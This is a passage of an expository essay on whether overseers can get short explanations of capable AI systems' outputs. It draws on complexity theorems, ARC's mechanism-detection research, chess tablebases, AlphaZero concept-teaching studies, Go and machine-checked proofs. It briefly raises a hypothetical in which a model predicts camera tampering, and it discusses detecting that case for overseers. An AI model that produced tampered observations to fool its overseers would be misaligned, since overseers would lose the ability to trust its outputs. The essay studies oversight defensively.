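A simpler argument for long justifications uses only counting. There are 2^m strings of m bits, but fewer than 2^(m − 20) descriptions more than 20 bits shorter than that. Each description picks out at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Therefore, almost no long string has a much shorter description.

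This matters when an overseer wants to understand a whole system. If an AI answers yes or no to each of a million possible requests, a table of its answers has a million bits. If the answers follow no pattern, no account of the whole table can be much shorter. An overseer who asks what the AI will do in every case may therefore need a million bits, even though the answer to any single request is only one bit.

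Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result about four conditions that can't all hold together:

- the AI works in an environment where the right outputs are complex
- the AI performs well
- its explanation is short enough for a person to interpret
- the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes

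They measure the complexity of an output y, given an input x, by the length C(y|x) of the shortest program that produces y from x. This is called Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the AI gives the output y a probability Q(y|x), and a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on x takes ℓ bits. With logarithms to base 2, Suzuki and Wang prove that

ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) − log Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

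The proof uses the explanation to build a description of the output. Anyone who can calculate the AI's probabilities can use a code with shorter codewords for likelier outputs, in which the codeword for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this codeword are enough to reconstruct y, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. If that program has a million bits and the AI gives y a probability of 2^−1000, the codeword takes about 1,000 bits, so the explanation must have at least about 999,000 bits, apart from a correction of about 40 bits and the constant.

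Suzuki and Wang point out that an account of the whole system can't be shorter, apart from a constant, than the account needed for any single input, because together with that input it also explains that one case. It may have to be much longer, as in the table of a million answers. An AI model's code and parameters (the numbers fixed in training) are always one completely faithful account of it. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year. At that rate, reading a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, would take four years.

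The theorem gives much less support than its title suggests to the idea that explanations get longer as AI systems become more capable. An output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output and print it. So the theorem requires almost no explanation for a yes-or-no decision. For a long report, it requires an explanation at most about as long as the report, and the overseer would have to read the report anyway. The theorem can require a longer explanation when the explanation must account for many cases at once.

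A faithful explanation in this sense lets the overseer predict what the AI will output, but not tell whether the output is right, so it is also not a warrant. In the drug example from the previous section, someone who could calculate the AI's every recommendation might still not know whether the drug has a slow side effect. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, which is close to asking for the decision-relevant facts. They leave proving a limit for such partial explanations to future work.

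Their measure also ignores computing time. "The smallest factor of 2^67 − 1 above 1" is a very short description of a number that took Cole three years of Sundays to find. A short description can therefore leave the overseer with a lot of work, and we can't work out how much from a theorem about description length.

### Why a trained system may be easier to explain

The counting argument is about all possible strings, but developers find an AI system by training, a search that uses limited computing power, rather than by picking one at random from all possible systems. That search was able to find whatever regularities the system relies on, so a similar search could perhaps find an explanation of them too.

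Paul Christiano develops this argument in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). He starts from the hope that an explanation of a model's behaviour has no more parameters than the model itself. His example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the behaviour to explain is that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together. If the explanation is no larger than the model, random search would find it at least as quickly as it would find the model. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument has to work at each step, and a small change to the model should need no more than an equally small change to the explanation.

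Christiano then gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of some regularity in the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation larger than the thing it explains.

Christiano's repair is to compare computing effort instead of size. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. They can produce a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance in the cells being simulated. A search for patterns that uses as much computation as simulating random cells should therefore find gliders about as soon as they appear. Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation never takes much more computation than finding and running the model. He considers this plausible, but says he has no strong argument that it always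 holds and no compelling counterexample.

Even if he is right, the explanation could be far too long for a person. At 16 bits per parameter, an explanation as large as GPT-3 would have 2.8 trillion bits and take about 700 years to read at Suzuki and Wang's rate. This limit on the explanation's length rises as models get larger. The selection argument is a reason to think an explanation won't become larger than the system it explains, but L(g) depends on whether it becomes too large for the overseer. Christiano says that requiring an explanation people can understand is much more demanding than requiring any explanation at all.

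He wants explanations for a different purpose. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may predict this because a smiling person is standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera. A program could use an explanation of the usual case to detect when the same prediction arises for a different reason and warn the overseer, who would only have to read the warning.

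This might fail if the two reasons are too hard to tell apart, a possibility that the center discusses in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Christiano suggests studying this problem with prime numbers. A quick test based on a theorem of Fermat's passes every prime, but it also passes some composite numbers, such as 561, unless the number used to test them shares a factor with them. He asks whether there is a mechanical way to turn a test with this flaw into one that reliably picks out primes.

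### The no-coincidence conjecture

Christiano's argument assumes that a trained model's behaviour has an explanation. Eric Neyman makes a closely related assumption precise in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). He starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of 10%, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain it.

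Neyman's version is about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give two different inputs the same output. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that behaves like a random shuffle would have this property only by an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none is around 1 in 10^445. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

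The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and satisfies both of these conditions:

- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V outputs 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π

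The advice string corresponds to the explanation, and V checks it. P(C) resembles a claim that a plan has no flaw. A single input can refute it, but confirming it by brute force means trying all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. Neyman notes that with 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. If NP = coNP, then whenever false claims of some kind have easily checked counterexamples, the true ones have short, easily checked proofs. Most computer scientists believe that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then under any fixed efficient method of checking, the shortest proofs of some "no flaw exists" claims grow faster than any polynomial. This is probably better support for the growing regime than Gödel's theorem, because overseers care about claims of this form. But NP ≠ coNP is unproven, and the argument concerns the hardest cases, which may be rare.

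The conjecture avoids this obstacle because it does not require a proof. V may output 1 for some circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Neyman estimates that such a circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, so he expects V to output 1 given only that the first n bits are unchanged. An overseer would then learn that it would be unsurprising for the circuit to have the property, but not whether it does.

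If the conjecture is true, explanations of this kind never have to grow exponentially with the size of the circuit. Neyman thinks their length can probably stay almost proportional to the circuit's size. When n is 100, one of the random circuits he describes has a million gates, and the advice might have a length in the millions, while trying every relevant input would take 2^200 runs. The advice would spare a computer a huge amount of work, though it would still be a lot for a person to read.

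If the conjecture is false, then for any efficient V that rejects 99% of random circuits, some circuits have this improbable property but no short advice that would let V recognise them. Neyman writes that the center might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, though he allows that the conjecture as worded might be false only for some uninteresting reason. He also suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

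Not every fact needs a reason, even on this view. Neyman's colleague Jacob Hilton considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. There are about a thousand of them, so around ten should occur by chance. An AI might rely on such a fact, and the overseer could at best check that it is true.

Later work has not settled the conjecture. Neyman reports experiments with small reversible circuits in which the structure responsible for the property was immediately visible. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. In 2025 the center turned to a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It now aims to learn more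 about a neural network's outputs than one would by running the network on random inputs. According to its later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this change has led to many concrete technical problems and progress on them.

Neyman says the center isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it doesn't think it can safely assume that people could understand the structures that matter for safety. This needn't put the overseer in the growing regime, because V would be one fixed algorithm that people could examine once, as they can a program that checks formal proofs. The explanations given to V could then run to billions of symbols, while the overseer read only V's output. But that output would be weaker evidence than a proof checker's, because V can output 1 for a circuit that doesn't have the property.

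## Chess: perfect endgame play and the ideas of AlphaZero

The theorems don't show how often people encounter a conclusion that has no short explanation. Chess offers some evidence, because computers have solved every endgame with seven or fewer pieces, and strong players have spent decades trying to learn from the solutions.

The solutions are stored in endgame tablebases. A tablebase is a file that covers every position with a given set of pieces. It records whether the side to move wins, loses or draws with perfect play, and often how long the win takes. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game:

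1. List every legal position with these pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move, at distance 0.
3. Mark a position as won if some legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if it has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they produce no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

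Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

The distance is the number of moves until mate, counting each side's moves separately. The winner tries to mate as quickly as possible, and the loser tries to delay it as long as possible. So a won position's distance is one more than the smallest distance among the lost positions it can reach in one move, and a lost position's distance is one more than the largest distance among the positions it can reach in one move.

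This makes each entry easy to check against its neighbours. If the table gives a position as won in 99 turns, some legal move must lead to a position lost in 98, and no move may lead to a position lost in fewer. Most positions have at most a few dozen legal moves, so a patient person who knows only the rules of chess could check an entry in minutes. If every entry passes, the whole table is correct, because entries at distance 1 depend only on checkmates, entries at distance 2 depend only on those at distance 1, and so on.

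This argument needs the distances because, in a table that recorded only "won" and "lost", positions in a loop could support each other's labels. Every entry would pass the check, even though the supposed winner could follow the table forever without giving mate.

Checking the seven-piece tables by hand would take about 13 million years at one position per second, because they cover more than 400 trillion positions. But a short program can check them all, and an overseer would only need to trust that program. If two tables disagree about a position, a person can also follow the disagreement from move to move until one table fails the check, much as a debate can narrow a dispute to one faulty step. For a seven-piece win, this takes at most about 1,100 turns.

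A tablebase gives the overseer an excellent way to check a move but no explanation of it. The only reason it contains for playing a move is that the resulting position is lost for the opponent.

### The longest wins

The longest forced mate takes 28 moves with three pieces on the board (including the kings), 43 with four, 127 with five, 262 with six and 549 with seven. A move here includes the opponent's reply. These figures don't account for the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so many of these wins would be draws in a real game.

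Researchers at Moscow State University completed the seven-piece tables in 2012, but nobody has completed the eight-piece tables. Marc Bourzutschky, who has solved many eight-piece endings, found a win that takes 584 moves, counting only up to the capture or promotion that turns the ending into a different one. The seven-piece record on that measure is 517 moves. An unsolved eight-piece ending may well contain a longer win.

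The six-piece record is an ending with rook and knight against two knights, which Lewis Stiller's program solved in 1991. In his essay *Stiller's Monsters*, the Dutch novelist and chess writer Tim Krabbé compared playing through the solution to having the meaning of life revealed, except that "it's in Estonian". In his view, a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

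Krabbé's verdict is one strong amateur's impression, and he didn't test any grandmasters. It is still easy to believe, because the pieces move around the board for more than two hundred moves without anything a person would recognise as progress. But there may be a short explanation that nobody has found, as Boolos's inference illustrates.

The number of pieces measures the size of the problem, not the capability gap, so the series from 28 to 549 is also not a graph of L(g). A tablebase plays perfectly with three pieces and with seven. A club player can also win with king and rook against king every time, so there is hardly any gap in the ability to win that ending. The gap becomes large as pieces are added, but the task changes too. To measure L(g), we would have to keep the task the same while the system improved, and in a solved ending no system can improve on perfect play.

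A long solution can have a short explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, nearly twice as many as the longest seven-piece chess win, which takes 549. Yet the method fits in a sentence: to move a stack, move everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the rest on top of it. Nobody knows a similarly short explanation for the 549-move win.

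### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, thought about this problem in terms of memory and calculation. A program can play an endgame by looking up every position in a table, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation. It can also store only the rules of chess and search ahead to mate, which takes little memory and a lot of calculation. People can't do either, and Michie argued in the early 1980s that they can use a method only if it needs little enough of both memory and calculation. He called the range of methods that people can use the "human window".

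King and rook against king can be won with a method short enough for a person to learn. The ending has 28,056 positions with the weaker side to move, not counting mirror images and rotations, and the longest win takes 16 moves with perfect play. Beginners can win without memorising these positions. The usual method is to confine the enemy king to a rectangle with the rook, bring up the other king to help, and shrink the rectangle until the enemy king is trapped at the edge. This often takes more moves than perfect play, but far fewer than the fifty allowed before a draw can be claimed.

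Computer scientists hoped that programs could find such methods on their own. J. Ross Quinlan had a program derive decision trees, branching series of yes-or-no questions, for positions with king and rook against king and knight. The trees compressed the table and classified the positions correctly, but Michie reported that chess experts couldn't make sense of them. Alen Shapiro's later trees also compressed the table, and they were easier to read because an expert first divided the problem into smaller questions and the program then derived a small tree for each.

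### An expert and an oracle

Two bishops against a knight is a much harder ending than rook against bare king. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position for the knight, and for more than a century players believed that it held the draw. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson solved the ending with a tablebase, which showed that the bishops nearly always win, although they can need up to 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate.

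John Roycroft, a British endgame authority who founded the magazine *EG*, tried to master this ending with the tablebase's help and described the attempt in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). The tablebase could give him the best move in any position, but not the reason it was best. Despite long study, he did not arrive at a complete method that other players could learn and use. He was only one student, and another might have done better, but his experience suggests that unlimited access to correct answers isn't enough to produce an explanation, even for an expert.

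A different experiment with Thompson's tablebases went better for the human. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook, an ending that textbooks treated as a routine win. He had fifty moves to win from a position that takes 31 with perfect play. The computer defended in ways the textbooks didn't cover, such as moving the rook far away from its king, and Browne failed. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again from another 31-move position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

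Browne had therefore learned to win without learning to play perfectly, though he took 19 more moves than necessary. He succeeded very narrowly, and a single game can't show how reliably he could have done it again. Still, an overseer with a few weeks to study might find this encouraging, because Browne evidently needed to learn far less than the table contains.

### Rules for winning with bishop and knight

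*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (Matej Guid, Martin Možina and colleagues, 2009) tries to extract teachable rules from a tablebase for the mate with bishop and knight against a bare king. The mate takes at most 33 moves, but even professionals get it wrong. Anna Ushenina failed to win it in 2013, when she was women's world champion.

The method combines a tablebase, a learning program and a chess expert. The program derives rules from example positions, then shows the expert positions that the rules get wrong. The expert explains, in ordinary chess terms, what matters in those positions. The program uses the explanation to improve its rules, and the process repeats.

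The result is a list of goals in order of priority. Checkmate comes first, followed by goals such as confining the enemy king near a corner of the bishop's colour, keeping it away from the other corners and driving it towards the edge. Simple goals, such as bringing the pieces closer, come near the bottom. The player looks a few moves ahead and aims for the highest goal within reach. This fits in Michie's window because the list is short enough to remember and the goals are close enough to calculate. The list doesn't identify the best move, and following it will often take longer than perfect play would.

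### Why winning may be easier to explain than perfect play

In these examples, we can describe how to win briefly, but no one knows a short description of perfect play. One reason is that perfect play requires the fastest win, which often leaves only one correct move. A player who only wants to win can choose any move that keeps the position winning, as long as they make progress.

The freedom to play any winning move, not just the fastest, doesn't shorten the description much by itself. Suppose that each position has 16 legal moves, of which one is the fastest win and four keep the win, and that these moves follow no pattern. A complete guide to perfect play then needs about four bits per position, and a guide to winning needs about two. For a million positions, that's two million bits instead of four million, which is still far too long for a person to use. The large reductions come from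 patterns, such as the shrinking rectangle, that cover thousands of positions at once. The freedom helps mainly because the player can follow a simple pattern even where the fastest win doesn't fit it.

A winning method also needs a measure of progress, or the player could keep a won position forever without winning. The tablebase uses distance to mate, and a beginner can use the size of the rectangle. Nobody has found a measure that a person could see on the board for the longest six- and seven-piece wins, so it's unknown whether these endings have short winning methods or only long ones.

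If someone did propose a short method, a program could test it against every position in the table. If it passed, an overseer could rely on it without having the chess skill to judge it. This situation is unusually good because the table already contains the right answers, whereas a company deciding whether to let an AI agent reorganise its software has no such table.

Tablebases are also an unfavourable case for explanation, because the program that builds one goes through every position without using general ideas. A trained neural network can't store an answer for every position in a full game of chess, so it has to rely on regularities. The selection argument gives some reason to expect that these can be explained.

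### Looking for ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game could continue.

Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and its network's internal states. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play. Human concepts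 may therefore be worst at describing the part of the network that most needs explaining. It's also possible that the deeper layers use the same concepts in a form that the test didn't detect.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published a revised account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in a journal in 2025.

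The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it explored but rated lower.

At every point in a line, a layer of the network has an internal state z, a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v that makes the weighted sum v · z higher along the chosen line than at the corresponding points of the inferior lines. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the comparison. Many lists of weights may satisfy these conditions, so they selected the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. They call this list a concept. Other positions count as examples of the concept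 if the same weights separate AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one.

This procedure can produce many useless results, such as weights that apply to only one position. It can also rediscover ideas that every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the concepts twice.

They first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students learned considerably more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of the examples, a student handled the concept as well as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

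To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters into the network, then extracted the main patterns in its internal states for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than the human patterns did, however many patterns they used. There was some reason to expect new concepts in the layers they chose, because in one of them the internal states varied in 8,269 independent directions across AlphaZero's games and 7,857 across the human ones.

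The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would remain.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were four of the world's best grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two players had the same concepts.

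In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to find the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they studied the same puzzles along with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
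|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16, but the journal version counts only 15 puzzles in that phase. Either way, this player improved by a single puzzle. For the other players, each puzzle is worth about eight percentage points. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

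Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which appears to be too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain might still be more than chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

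The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues gave some of the AI students random positions instead of examples of the concept, but didn't do the same with the grandmasters. A player who had spent the second phase studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions might have improved just as much, for example by learning only that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because they already search routinely for surprising moves. The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier by chance, since the allocation was random and the numbers were small.

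One of the puzzles shows more clearly what a grandmaster might have learned. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. This takes White an extra move, but it draws the pawn to h6. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six points together. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

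That explanation took one paragraph, and a strong player could follow it in a minute or two, but it explains only one move. The concept was supposed to connect this puzzle with others, including one in which White quietly moves the queen to d2 and later offers a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They say their descriptions may not capture the concept's full depth. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, so the examples may have conveyed something the description leaves out.

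The explanation also depends on AlphaZero's judgement that White stands better after the queen sacrifice. A grandmaster can see why an exposed king matters, but that isn't enough to show that it matters more than three points of material. The reason to believe it does comes mostly from AlphaZero's calculations and its record of winning.

### What the filter leaves out

If the improvement is real, experts can learn some superhuman chess ideas from only four worked examples each, but it doesn't follow that they can learn most of them this way. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a neural network could learn quickly from examples, so we can't infer from the study what fraction of AlphaZero's advantage consists of such concepts. We can't infer it from the 97.6% of candidates that failed either, since many of them may have been meaningless or already familiar to the earlier versions of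 AlphaZero. The method also looked only for concepts that a single sparse list of weights can represent. A plan that depends on several concepts at once might be harder to find and explain.

The study involved some of the people closest to AlphaZero in ability. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could acquire this knowledge, and they say other players might need a different kind of teaching. A club player may need several more explanatory steps to see why "the black king is exposed" is a reason to give up a queen. The study gives a rough observation at one capability gap. The researchers didn't teach the same ideas to weaker players or compare AlphaZero's ideas with those of a less capable program, so the results don't show how L(g) changes.

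Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed 27 of the 51 puzzles. Grandmasters asked to approve AlphaZero's moves in such positions would still disagree with it about half the time, and would usually do better to let it play. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters might have learned more with unlimited time, or by trying their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replied, though either change would make the explanation longer.

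### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had to learn from programs that are even further ahead of them. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), no human has been rated above 3,900 Elo, while AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

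Go players still improved. *Computers and chess masters* reviews research in which the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program using similar methods appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two percentage points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Korean players doing military service, who didn't have the program, showed no significant improvement over the same period. The Go evidence is stronger than the chess study in one respect, because the soldiers served as a control group, though players weren't assigned to it at random.

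Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They found that players' decisions improved after superhuman Go programs appeared, and that players tried more moves that nobody had played before. These new moves were associated with better decisions, which suggests that players did more than memorise a few of AlphaGo's openings.

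It is less clear how much they understood. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as the program. A player can copy an opening move because the program rates it highly, without knowing why it's good. Copying it would improve the player's results, and the player's decisions would also score higher if a program rated them. But the player would be no better at judging an unfamiliar move that a program proposed, which is the ability that matters for overseers.

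The improvement levelled off after two years, even though players could keep studying with the program for as long as they liked and it remained vastly stronger than they were. They may have quickly learned the ideas that are easy to pass on and been left with the harder ones. Or human players may be limited in how far they can calculate during a game, in which case understanding more ideas might not have helped them much.

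### A strategy that people could learn but not find

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn from machines, using a larger experiment with a proper control group. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely find this strategy. An AI system found it in less than five minutes by practising on a thousand networks.

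Brinkmann and colleagues divided the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines. Later players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the same networks themselves. They knew the previous players' average scores but not which players were machines.

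In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, people in the next generation always learned it, and nine of the 15 populations kept it through the last generation. By then, the players were learning from people who had learned from other people. About 30% to 50% of players in each later generation also described in their own words the strategy of accepting losses, but nobody passed these descriptions on.

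This is good evidence that a strategy can be very hard to find and still easy to learn by watching. It doesn't show how common such strategies are, because Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that the best strategy would be hard for people to discover but easy to copy, with an obvious benefit. The strategy can also be explained in one sentence. Even so, six populations lost it once the machines were gone.

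Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than people can. They say that, unlike AlphaGo and AlphaZero, it has not yet given human experts new intuitions about the problem. Biologists use its predictions anyway, and they can check important ones by measuring the protein's shape in a laboratory.

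## Mathematical proofs made by machines

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematicians can accept a theorem whose proof no person has read. They have been arguing for fifty years about whether a computer's check is enough.

### Four colours

The four-colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that built on the main idea of Kempe's failed proof of 1879. They supposed that some maps need five colours, then drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that this map couldn't contain any of them, because each arrangement would let a four-colouring of some smaller map be turned into a four-colouring of the whole.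 The program ran for more than a thousand hours.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997, with only 633 arrangements to check, but they still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which the proof assistant Coq checked both the human reasoning and the computer's cases. No proof that a person could check by hand has won general acceptance.

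### A colouring that fails at 7,825

A much longer proof settles whether every whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this is possible if n is 7,824 but not if n is 7,825. It is also impossible for any larger n, because a valid colouring of a longer list would include a valid colouring of the first 7,825 numbers.

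The two answers need very different proofs. For 7,824, one good colouring is enough. It takes up about a kilobyte, and a patient person could check it against the roughly 9,500 triples in a couple of weeks. For 7,825, Heule and colleagues had to rule out all 2^7825 possible colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

A reader can easily see how a particular colouring can fail. If 625 and 7,800 are red while 5,180 and 5,865 are blue, 7,825 can't be either colour, because it forms a Pythagorean triple with each pair. The proof has to show that every good colouring of the first 7,824 numbers rules out both colours for 7,825 in this way.

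A program first divided the problem into cases by picking a number, treating "red" and "blue" as separate cases, and filling in whatever colours followed. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red. It then split each case again on another number, giving priority to numbers whose colours would force many others. This produced about a million cases, and a second program searched each one until it found a contradiction. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores.

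As it worked, the search program wrote down new conditions that it had derived. One condition that it could derive is "at least one of 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 is red." A checker can confirm this by supposing that all five are blue and following the consequences:

1. 9 and 12 are blue, so 15 must be red.
2. 12 and 16 are blue, so 20 must be red.
3. 15 and 20 are red, so 25 must be blue.
4. 7 and 24 are blue, so 25 must be red, which contradicts step 3.

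The condition therefore holds, and the checker can use it to confirm later ones. The check doesn't depend on why the search program added the condition. At the end of the proof, the conditions contradict each other without any further assumption, so no good colouring exists. The complete list takes up almost 200 terabytes. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang estimate, a person would need about 400,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which a computer can rebuild the rest. Reading that version would take about 140 years.

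Nobody seems to have found a proof that a person could read, or a reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825 in particular. There may be no such proof or reason. But Heule and colleagues didn't prove that every proof must be long, so this isn't a known case of a statement whose shortest proof is enormous, as described in Gödel's speed-up theorem.

The same program could handle both numbers, so the jump from a kilobyte to 200 terabytes comes from the difference in the kind of claim. Showing that no good colouring exists is like showing that a plan has no flaw, because both require ruling out every possibility.

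### Tymoczko's objection

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. He held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end, and nobody could do that with this one. He accepted the theorem but thought mathematicians now believed it partly on experimental evidence about a machine's reliability.

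Tymoczko made the point with a story about Mars, where a brilliant mathematician named Simon proves one result after another. The other Martians can follow some of his proofs, but others are too long for them. Since Simon has always been right, they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko argued that accepting a theorem because a computer has checked it has the same form as accepting it because Simon says so.

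The Martians are in much the same position as the overseer of a highly capable AI system. But a computer that only checks proofs is much less like Simon. To rely on Simon, the Martians need him to be competent and honest about every new theorem. A proof checker applies the same few rules to every proof, so people need to examine it only once. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2017), Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp proved in Coq that their checker accepts only valid proofs, and then ran it on the entire 200-terabyte proof.

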